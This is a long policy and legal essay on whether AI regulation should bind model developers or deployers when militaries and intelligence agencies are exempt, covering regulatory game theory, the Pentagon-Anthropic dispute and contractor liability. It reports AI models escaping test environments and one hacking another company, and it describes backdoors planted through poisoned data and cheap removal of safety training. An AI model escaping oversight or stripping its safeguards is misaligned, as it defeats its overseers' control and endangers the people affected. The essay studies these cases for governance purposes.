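If the military command's targeting system misses the line that identifies a building as a school, the developer will have had the first chance to catch the weakness, because it tested the model before anyone built the system on it. Supporters of model-based duties argue that the developer may be the only party with a duty when the deployer is exempt, that some dangers exist before a customer chooses a use, and that one test of the model can protect every customer.

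### The developer may be the only party still bound

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a commercial model keeps its duties even when the command and its contractor have none. Most international agreements also contain a national security exception, which Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* describes as a safe harbour for military AI. If a legislature puts every duty on the user and then exempts the user, no one has any duties. A duty on the developer can still apply when the user is exempt, because it doesn't depend on who the customer is.

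Critics can object that attaching duties to the model gives a private company influence over a country's armed forces. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls this "supplier boundary control", meaning that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what a military can do. Officers are accountable to voters through ministers, while a developer is accountable mainly to its owners. A general would have a legitimate complaint if they discovered during a campaign that an update had made the model more cautious.

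That complaint is stronger against a company's usage policy than against a statute. A parliament that requires every developer to test its models has made a sovereign decision, and no single company chooses the limits. A duty to test for missed details and disclose the results also leaves the commander free to use the model. The objection still has some force when the duty changes how the model behaves. If the law makes a developer reduce the risk of cyberattacks, for example, the model may refuse requests from a military cyber unit. Legislators could let the developer supply that unit with a less restricted version, provided the developer tests that version too.

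A bigger weakness is that the argument shows only that a duty on the developer is better than none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, warn that regulating only developers risks giving a "free pass" to companies that adapt AI for dangerous uses. An exempt deployer already escapes the rules, and placing a duty on the developer can't change that.

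### Dangers that exist before anyone chooses a use

The model in the running example overlooks details in the middle of long files whether it is ranking patients or buildings. Other flaws are harder for a customer to find. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The command could test the model for months without using the trigger. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that commercial general-purpose models give adversaries more ways to attack the military systems built on them.

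Theft is another danger that doesn't depend on the customer's use. A thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its refusals and use it for anything. The command can guard its own copy but not the developer's servers. A model's abilities can also leak without its parameters. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw in OpenAI's service that let researchers move reasoning traces, the model's written working, from one model to another. Competitors could use such traces to train a rival more cheaply.

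AI models sometimes cause harm before they have any customers. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company. The company was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal models also escaped testing. A duty on customers would not have covered these attacks.

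Only the developer can do some of the work needed to prevent such harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which the developer must take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, making the model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, and monitoring for illicit requests. An intelligence agency can't check training data it has never seen, even if its engineers are excellent. Monitoring is the least convincing item on the list for this kind of customer, because the developer may see no requests from a classified network.

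Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make the best case against this argument. They consider a general-purpose model a poor target for regulation because the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, with different risks each time. The features these uses share are mostly technical, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, and are poor predictors of the harm a particular use may cause. Rules for models therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

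The criticism applies to the computing thresholds in the EU and American laws. Nobody can tell from the computing power used to train a model whether it will overlook a school. But the thresholds only determine which developers have duties. The duties can be more specific, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft.

Wang and colleagues' objection is most persuasive for harms that depend on the setting, which the user can usually judge better. It is much weaker for theft or a planted backdoor, which are problems in a children's story app as well as in a command centre. It applies partly to unreliability, which depends on both the model and the use.

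### One test for every customer

If the developer finds and fixes a fault once, the hospital, the police force, the agency and the command don't each have to find it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes an economic version of this argument, using game theory to study one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The developer's safety training improves every firm's product, so its benefit grows with the number of firms it supplies, while a firm's own training improves only that firm's product.

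The developer may still do too little safety work. It negotiates a fee with each firm separately and can't recover the full value of that work, even when the firms together would pay for more. A legal minimum could make up some of the shortfall. Exempt customers would benefit too, and the command might need this help more than most, because secrecy makes it harder to compare failures with other users.

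This assumes that a general test reveals how the model will perform in practice, which Wang and colleagues doubt. Evaluators can test a system built for one task against known answers from that task. A general-purpose model has no single task, so they test broad abilities, often with multiple-choice questions. The link between those scores and real work is often "quite tenuous". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that defence systems built on such models should have to meet established risk thresholds like any other defence system. Passing a general reasoning test wouldn't show that a targeting system meets them.

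Different customers may also get different models. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed Pentagon contracts to build military prototypes. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the prototypes became the basis of tools the Pentagon now uses on classified networks. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced two more military products, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that test results for one checkpoint, a saved version of a model, don't describe the next version.

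These objections show that one test is not enough, but they don't refute the case for a shared test. A developer can look for common weaknesses in the original model and repeat the same test on each new version. For fine-tuned models like those in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a full audit takes only minutes to hours of computing, but getting access to the model is harder.

That paper also describes a way to handle versions that don't exist yet. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medical device, it can also approve a plan for future changes. The plan sets out how the company may retrain the device's software and which tests each new version must pass. If the company follows it, planned changes need no new application. A developer could agree on a similar plan before training a secret military version, and staff with security clearance could run the tests. The command would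 still have to test the finished targeting system on its own kind of files.

### A game between a developer and a specialist

Laufer and colleagues use a mathematical game to study what happens when the law regulates the developer, the company that adapts its technology, or both. They call the second company a domain specialist. In the running example, this could be the contractor that builds the hospital's triage system, or the hospital itself if it does the work. The game has five steps:

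1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The developer's share is *d*, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The developer brings the technology to safety level *b0*, at a cost of *c0* × *b0*².
4. The specialist raises it to the final level *b1*, at a cost of *c1* × (*b1* − *b0*)². It can leave the level unchanged but can't lower it.
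5. The product earns *r* × *b1*, and the companies divide the money as agreed.

The costs are squared, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Revenue rises with final safety, which gives both companies a reason to invest even without rules. But each would rather let the other pay. Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Their profits are:

- **Developer:** *d* × *r* × *b1* − *c0* × *b0*²
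- **Specialist:** (1 − *d*) × *r* × *b1* − *c1* × (*b1* − *b0*)²

Without regulation, the developer's best choice is *b0* = *d* × *r* / (2 × *c0*). The specialist then adds (1 − *d*) × *r* / (2 × *c1*), regardless of *b0*.

In the paper's example, *c0*, *c1* and *r* all equal 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. The developer chooses *b0* = 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the final level is *b1* = 0.5. Each company receives 0.25, half of the 0.5 in revenue, and earns 0.1875 after a cost of 0.0625.

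### How a weak floor can backfire

The paper's main theorem is about minimum safety requirements that apply only to the specialist. As long as both companies get some of the revenue, there is always a requirement below the unregulated safety level that makes the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation.

Suppose the floor is 0.49, just below the 0.5 the companies would reach without it. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing, so with the equal split unchanged, the developer drops to *b0* = 0. The specialist does all the work and stops at the legal minimum, *b1* = 0.49. It earns only 0.0049, barely enough to keep it in the deal, while the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

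In the paper's full version of the example, the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the floor. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, while the specialist earns nothing. The final level is again 0.49.

A fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but safety can fall further. If the split is equal and stays fixed, the formulas imply that any floor above 0.375 and below 0.5 lowers safety, by as much as almost a quarter. A floor of 0.5 or more can't lower safety, because the specialist would have to do at least as well as the unregulated companies.

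If the regulator instead sets floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than either earned without rules. Both companies would gain if both invested more, but the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking a promise to do so. A legal floor makes that promise credible by requiring the investment. Laufer and colleagues therefore support duties on the model alongside duties on the use.

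### The same formulas with an exempt deployer

Laufer and colleagues don't discuss exempt users. The figures in this part are this reference's own calculation, using their formulas with the same costs, revenue and equal split, but with the deployer in place of the specialist.

If the law sets a floor of 0.4 for the developer only, the developer does the minimum, so *b0* = 0.4. An exempt deployer that values safety as much as an ordinary one still adds 0.25, which gives *b1* = 0.65. If the deployer gains nothing from safety, it adds nothing and *b1* stays at 0.4. Without the floor, *b1* would have been only 0.25 for that deployer. The developer still makes a profit in both cases, assuming its own earnings from safety follow the same formula.

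A real army is somewhere between these cases. It will pay for a system that doesn't fire on its own soldiers, but an intelligence agency may gain little from preventing errors whose victims never learn what happened.

Regulation could also backfire on an exempt deployer when it applies to somebody else. Suppose hospitals have a floor of 0.49 and the command has none. The developer sells both the same model, but the command is too small a customer to influence the developer's decisions. The developer cuts its own contribution to 0. The hospital must still reach 0.49, while the command adds only its usual 0.25.

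| Rules | Developer's level (*b0*) | Exempt deployer's final level (*b1*) if it values safety | Exempt deployer's final level (*b1*) if it gains nothing from safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Floor of 0.4 on the developer | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Floor of 0.49 on hospitals only | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

On these numbers, the weak hospital rule reduces the hospital's safety by 2% and the command's by at least half. This is a stronger reason for model-based duties than the original example offers, because the exempt deployer has no minimum safety standard of its own.

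### Where the game departs from real purchases

The calculation depends on the rule that nobody can lower the safety level after the developer has finished, but a government buyer can ask for it to be lowered. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained by Biddle, in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever version it signed, the Pentagon evidently wanted fewer refusals.

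If the deployer wanted to remove safeguards and could do so easily, the final safety level could fall to 0 even though the developer had met its floor. But fewer refusals don't always make a system less safe. An army doctor who asks how to treat nerve gas victims is better off with a model that answers. The game represents safety as a single number, which doesn't separate useful answers from dangerous ones.

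The results are also theoretical. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 further games in which companies chose both safety and performance, and found backfiring there too. The simulations show that backfiring isn't limited to one example, but they can't show that any real developer has cut its safety work because regulators imposed duties on its customers.

Tsoy's study gives a reason for doubt, because in its game a floor on either the developer or its customers never reduces the developer's investment or the total. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier game partly to modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. In the earlier game, the companies fix their shares before the developer invests, so a developer that does less keeps its share and leaves the specialist with the cost. In Tsoy's game, they agree the fee after the developer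 invests, so the developer can charge for some of the work that a safer model saves the customer.

Tsoy's formulas also suggest that a safety floor for developers is less useful when the customer is an ordinary firm. A firm that receives a safer model cuts its own safety spending to match, so the total rises only when the developer does more than the firm originally wanted. The floor matters most when the customer would have done little itself, which may well be true of an exempt deployer that faces no penalties for accidents.

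But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, and the customers are firms competing for sales, unlike armies. Theory alone is a weak basis for choosing between the two games. Both suggest that a duty on the developer can help a customer that does nothing for safety, as long as the customer doesn't undo the developer's work.

### Duties that lapse when someone changes the model

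Undoing a model's safety training is often cheap. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research on companies that modify other companies' models. Several teams removed a model's safety training at low cost while keeping most of its abilities. One team used OpenAI's own customer interface to secretly train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions. Another found that even harmless training data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A contractor that trained a model on military maintenance manuals could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

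Modification can also make a model more capable. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, so a contractor could change a model substantially and stay far below the European Commission's one-third threshold for taking on a developer's duties.

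Companies can also plan their changes around the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how the deployer of a high-risk system could avoid a provider's duties by adjusting the model's instructions instead of retraining it. The effect might be the same, but the deployer could argue that it had made no "substantial modification". This tactic is more useful to a police force than to a military contractor, because the EU AI Act already excludes exclusively military systems.

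It can be unclear whether a modification has changed the model or only the system around it. Sun and colleagues warn that the blurred boundary between the two makes it hard to tell who is responsible afterwards. By their definitions, retraining changes the model, while removing a separate filter changes only the system.

Regulating developers as firms would solve part of the problem. Ball points out that developers adjust their models almost weekly. A firm's duties would carry over to each new version, including one trained for a defence ministry, but they wouldn't cover changes an outside contractor made to its own copy.

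Williams and colleagues consider three other approaches. Legislators could regulate the companies that modify models, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They expect that duties on the original developers will be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. But developers cannot foresee every change, and restricting modification too tightly may block useful work. They also found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused it.

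A duty placed directly on a military contractor would work only if legislators narrowed the exemption, and voluntary guidance is something the contractor could ignore. A duty on the original developer is easier to impose. If the developer hosts the model, the law could require it to restrict what customers may change and to test each modified version. If the developer hands over the parameters, it can test beforehand how the model behaves with its refusals removed and warn the contractor about what it finds. It can't make the contractor repeat those tests after retraining unless the contract requires them.

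## What is the case for attaching duties to the use?

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still not know whether a customer will use it to rank patients or military targets. Supporters of use-based duties therefore want the law to regulate whoever chooses the use. Some argue that harm depends on context, which a test of the model can't capture. Others argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country uses force and surveillance. Both arguments depend on some law governing the user, which is in doubt when the user is exempt from AI law.

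### The same output in different hands

A model's list of every place a phone has been this week could help rescuers find a lost hiker. It could also help an intelligence agency identify a journalist's source, or a drone crew find someone to kill. The list is the same in each case, so no test of the model could show the developer how the list would be used.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety can't be answered until somebody specifies the context. Their main example is a phishing email, which looks like an ordinary work email asking the reader to click a link before a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask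 a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, where the attacker uses the output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also doubt that developers will look hard for this kind of misuse. A developer that found its model useful to hackers might have no way to fix the problem, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have outsiders do the testing, mainly to give early warning of what attackers can do.

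### Where the context argument is weaker

Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about deliberate misuse. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they set aside cases where people rely too much on a flawed model for legal or medical advice, where they say it makes sense to study the model. The military command's system that misses a line about a school is much closer to bad medical advice than to phishing, so their essay gives the developer no reason to skip a test for missed details.

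They also accept that some content is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They first included sexual images made without consent, then corrected this after a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer may still choose to block all such images, because users lose far less than they would if it blocked all emails. The EU's 2026 ban on these images places separate duties on suppliers and deployers.

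Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to make blanket statements ruling out either. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider model testing or refusal training useless, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

AI agents have since weakened the phishing example. In 2024 it was natural to imagine a model that wrote one email and had no other context. An agent might research the victim, write the email, build the fake web page and take over the account, which would give it most of the missing context. But a customer can still divide the work between separate sessions. A military contractor might do so without meaning to deceive anyone, because one part of its system reads files and another plans strikes. The essay also barely covers harm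 that no user intended, such as the hacking attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

The argument has a further problem when the deployer is exempt. An email provider can filter a criminal's messages because the provider and the criminal are separate parties. When an army uses a model, most of the defences outside the model are the army's own staff, such as the officer who opens the file and the lawyer who reviews the strike. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring whoever hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. On a classified network, the host may be the defence department, which would have to report on itself, or its contractor, which would have to report on its customer.

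### Why elected governments should decide

The argument from accountability became prominent during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement on 27 February, reproduced by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defence Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should determine the future of the armed forces. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Breaking Defense. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company"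 (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the think tank that supported the government in court, makes the same case at greater length. O'Neill (2026) writes in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that in national defence "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". Her colleague Thayer objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He wants the terms of war set by "those most accountable to the American people", not by companies seeking profit.

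This argument holds whether or not Anthropic's two limits were good ones, because a rule that lets suppliers set limits also lets them set bad ones. Suppose the owner of another developer disliked one of America's allies and banned any use of the company's model to defend that country. Many people who supported Anthropic would object, probably because voters had never chosen this policy and couldn't remove the person who had.

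The argument is weaker as a defence of "any lawful use" clauses. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) says that a debate about the government's legal power to conduct mass surveillance is "better had in Congress" than in a contract dispute. That is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but the clause came from the defence secretary, and Congress never voted on it. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy containing the order also listed "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to be removed. Voters can't easily hold officials to account for that choice if the resulting uses are secret.

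Anthropic accepted much of the premise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) supports every lawful national security use except the two the company had ruled out. The remaining dispute is whether the law sufficiently limits those two uses.

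### Buying data about citizens

According to Zeale (2026), Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, argued that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal and that the department would never do it. If he is right, Anthropic's ban on it was unnecessary.

Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), disagree in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, filed in March 2026 with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Their main example is data that people create when they carry a phone or use an app. Commercial brokers collect and sell this data, and the government is a major customer.

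The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. Military customers also bought data from X-Mode, a company that paid developers to include its code in their apps, which included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The National Security Agency bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

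An agency would often need a court's permission to demand similar data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to get seven days of a person's past location records from a phone company. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits what agencies can demand from communications companies, but it doesn't cover purchases from data brokers. The main statute on foreign intelligence surveillance doesn't explicitly cover them either. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers *Carpenter* a narrow ruling that doesn't address purchases. The office that oversees US intelligence has suggested that the seller may be able to consent to the sale without asking the people the data describes.

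The Pentagon's internal rules add few limits. A 2016 manual lets staff intentionally collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe it necessary for one of the department's functions. The department counts anything the public can buy as publicly available. The law of armed conflict governs conduct in war, so it doesn't limit what information a government buys about its own citizens in peacetime.

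AI makes this gap more serious. A dataset might contain the movements of thousands of phones without any names. Analysts once needed weeks or months to work through that much data, which gave people some practical protection. The ACLU and CDT point out that AI can match phones to names faster than any human and combine their movements with browsing records and social media posts. The agency now learns far more from the purchase, which is as lawful as before.

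The two groups also argue that the executive branch can stretch the word "lawful" in secret. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every phone call in the United States under a statute that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved warrantless wiretapping, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. People who suspect they are under surveillance usually can't prove it, so courts often dismiss their cases.

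These are old examples, and the ACLU and CDT were writing in support of one side. Congress did eventually correct the problem by ending the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden leaked the programme's existence. The brief is persuasive on the narrower point about purchases, because the agencies' own statements show that they believe they can buy the data without a warrant.

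A supplier's limits also have gaps. The brief cites reporting that Anthropic did not object to the use of its models on information collected under the foreign intelligence statute. That information may include Americans' messages with the nearly 300,000 foreign targets of one surveillance programme. OpenAI's ban covers only intentional surveillance of Americans. According to the ACLU and CDT, agencies often buy global datasets that they know include Americans, then call the collection of Americans' data unintentional.

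### Weapons that select their own targets

The ACLU and CDT call fully autonomous weapons a matter of significant public importance but do not address them in their brief. The Pentagon has a better answer on these weapons than on bought data, because established law already covers attacks.

Under the law of armed conflict, commanders may attack only military targets. They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, which include checking that a target is military. These duties apply to people, whatever tools they use, so a commander can't pass responsibility to the software. They bind the military command even though the EU AI Act doesn't. A soldier who commits a serious violation can go to prison, while a customer that breaks a usage policy can at most lose its contract.

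But these rules do not specify whether a person must approve each target, how often targeting software may be wrong, or how an army should test it. No treaty in force bans a weapon merely because it selects its own targets, and no general US statute appears to either. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

Suppose the military command stops requiring an officer to approve each strike. The system fails to detect the line in a file that identifies a building as a school, and a missile hits the building. Investigators would ask what the commander knew, or could reasonably have found out, before the attack. The commander might answer that the system had performed well in exercises and that there was no time to read every file. That might be a good legal answer if the system was defending a base against an attack already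 under way, but it would be much weaker if the building had been on the target list for a week. The law does not specify in advance, in either case, that somebody has to open the file.

Limiting use to what is "lawful" therefore fails for a different reason in each example. No statute clearly covers an agency that buys location data. The rules on attacks cover the command, but they set a general standard and let the command decide how reliable its software must be, which was Anthropic's concern about autonomous warfare.

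Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. That describes its policy in February 2026, but an "any lawful use" clause would let the department change the policy without asking its supplier. Markey (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands". Congress could write that requirement into a statute, which would also satisfy those who want elected representatives to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses potential issues for Congress raised by the dispute.

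### Is declining a use the same as controlling it?

Anthropic denies that its limits amounted to a veto. In its appeal, it accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and pointed out that it has no control over a model the department is already running. On this view, a supplier that declines a use decides only what it will sell. The military can still do what the supplier refused to support, using another company's model or no model at all.

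*Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026), written before the courts ruled, similarly argues that a buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can let the contract end and go to a competitor, as buyers routinely do. Even Thayer expects this to happen. He recalls that Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI with military drones, after its employees protested, and that Palantir was ready to take its place.

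The counter-reply is that an army can't change suppliers in the middle of a battle. Endrias and Rozenshtein concede that a supplier with the power to restrict uses during military operations creates "a single point of failure". O'Neill argues that once a company is "materially intertwined" with national security work, the government may treat the company's conditions as a supply chain problem. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, finding support for the view that the "continued integration" of Claude into the department's systems posed a risk.

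The department depended on Claude. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk but allowed up to six months to replace the model. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American strikes on Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after President Trump announced his ban.

An army that depends on a model has a serious complaint if the developer adds a restriction after the army has planned around it, but a weaker one if the army accepted the restriction before it began. Anthropic's two bans were in the terms for the department's work from the start, and the department later asked to change them. Even a restriction agreed at the start can cause trouble if it is vague. Thayer criticises Anthropic's limits as vague, and the two sides could well have disagreed during an operation about what counted as mass surveillance. Clear definitions, a second supplier and a long notice period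 would reduce the risk without removing the limits.

The reply also weakens the case for relying on suppliers to protect the public. If a refusal leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, it may keep one company's model out of a surveillance programme without stopping the programme. Thayer's example of Project Maven suggests this often happens. A refusal can delay a use, raise its cost or bring it to public attention, but people under surveillance would still need a rule that binds the agency.

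### The law that has to bind an exempt deployer

An ordinary deployer, such as a hospital, has use-based duties under the AI law. When the AI law exempts a deployer, attaching duties to the use works only if other law binds that deployer. A contract that allows "any lawful use" is then only as strict as that other law.

| Exempt use | Law that still applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A US intelligence agency analyses bought location data | The Fourth Amendment, though agencies dispute that it covers purchases; internal rules | Whether the agency needs a warrant, and what it may infer with AI |
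| A European intelligence agency ranks intercepted messages | The European Convention on Human Rights | How accurate the ranking must be |
| A military command ranks or attacks targets | The law of armed conflict; for US weapons, Directive 3000.09 | How reliable the system must be, and whether a person must approve each target |

Most of this law is older than the models it now has to govern. Surveillance law mainly regulates how an agency obtains information, while AI changes what the agency can learn from information it already has. To replace the missing AI duties, a law would have to restrict analysis as well as collection. For the military command, it would have to turn "feasible precautions" into requirements officers can check before an attack, such as a test of the model on the kind of files the command uses and a rule about who must open those files.

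Rules on use don't have to be in an AI law, so a legislature could adopt them without narrowing any AI exemption. If Congress required a warrant to buy a person's location history, an intelligence agency would need one whether its analysts studied the data by hand or with any company's model.

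## Who is liable for harm when the deployer cannot be sued?

If the military command's system misses the line about the school and a missile hits the school, the children's parents will usually be unable to sue the army. Their lawyers will then look to sue either the contractor that built the targeting system or the developer of the model. If developers expected to pay for such deaths, they would have a reason to test for missed details even where no AI law required it. But in the United States, some of the rules that protect the government also protect its suppliers.

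### What the US government's immunity covers

People can sue the US government only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits for many injuries, but it excludes claims based on discretionary decisions, such as the choice of a helicopter's design. It also excludes claims arising from combat by the armed forces in wartime (the combatant-activities exception) and claims that arise in a foreign country. The foreign-country exception would probably defeat the parents' claim if the school was abroad.

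In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government for injuries connected with their service. If the command's system mistook a soldier for an enemy, the soldier could therefore sue only the suppliers. Under a 1977 ruling, a supplier that pays an injured soldier can't recover the money from the government, even if officers were partly to blame.

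In 2016, Germany's highest civil court held that the country's state liability law didn't cover its army's operations abroad. It rejected claims by relatives of Afghans killed in a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz.

### The contractor defence in Boyle

American suppliers rely mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash in training. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required it to open outward. The Court reasoned that if nobody can sue the government for choosing a design, state law shouldn't punish the company for building it. A supplier can defeat a claim about a design defect if:

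1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

The third condition is there because suppliers could otherwise gain by keeping quiet about risks.

Lower courts later gave contractors much broader protection in war zones. The Supreme Court ended that in April 2026, in a case about a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, a Taliban operative, worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him, and the explosion left Hencely permanently disabled. An army investigation found Fluor primarily responsible, because its staff had let the bomber take tools he didn't need and walk around the base without an escort.

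The lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit against Fluor, a military contractor. They read the combatant-activities exception as also blocking state-law claims against contractors under military command, even those that had disobeyed the military. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the exception itself doesn't apply to contractors, and that any similar protection for them could cover only conduct that can fairly be treated as the military's own. Fluor had no such protection because the army had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did.

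Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the army for clearing the bomber to work on the base, and might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. His concern is reasonable and would apply even more to the school, since the developer would surely argue that an officer should have opened the file. But that is a reason for Congress to write a rule, as it has done for contractors that test atomic weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists similar protection for combat contractors as an option, along with laws that would narrow their protection. For now, defence contractors are likely to rethink their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

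### A commercial model bought off the shelf

No court appears to have applied the *Boyle* test to an AI model, so the analysis of this case and the next is a prediction based on older rulings.

Suppose the command uses the same model as the hospital. The developer's defence would probably fail on the first condition, because the government approved no specification for how the model reads long files. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Hencely*, *Boyle* generally doesn't protect a supplier that sold a stock product or whose contract didn't address the defect. In *Boyle*'s example, a manufacturer whose contract specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity can meet the contract and still include the safety features that state law requires. Similarly, a developer can supply a model that ranks files and make sure it reads them to the end.

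The developer might reply that the Pentagon tests models before accepting them. This argument is weak the first time the Pentagon buys the model, because checking whether a finished product is good enough is different from choosing its design. It is stronger if the tests reveal the missed details and the Pentagon orders the next version anyway. In 1993 a federal appeals court accepted that the government can approve a design by reordering equipment it knows to be flawed.

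An "any lawful use" clause wouldn't help the developer much, because it permits the command to use the model for targeting but doesn't specify how to build the model.

Even if the developer loses the defence, the parents would still have to prove negligence or a defect under state law, and American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. If the developer hosts the model, a court might treat the contract as one for services, which *Boyle* didn't address. The developer would then have to rely on an older rule, from a 1940 case about dikes on the Missouri River, which protects a contractor only for doing what the government validly authorised.

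### A version without safeguards

Now suppose the Pentagon asks for a version with fewer safeguards, as it did with the government version of Claude. The contract requires the developer to switch off a particular filter and retrain the model until it refuses fewer than 1% of a set of test requests about strikes. An officer later tells the system to attack everything above a certain score, the model complies, and the missile hits the school. The parents argue that a reasonably safe model would have refused.

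These specifications are precise and the developer met them, so the outcome depends on the third condition, the warning. If the developer knew that the retrained model would also accept plainly reckless orders, it had to tell the Pentagon, unless the Pentagon already knew. A vaguer contract might not meet the first condition. A request for a model that "rarely refuses", for example, is more like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, because it sets a result and leaves the method to the developer.

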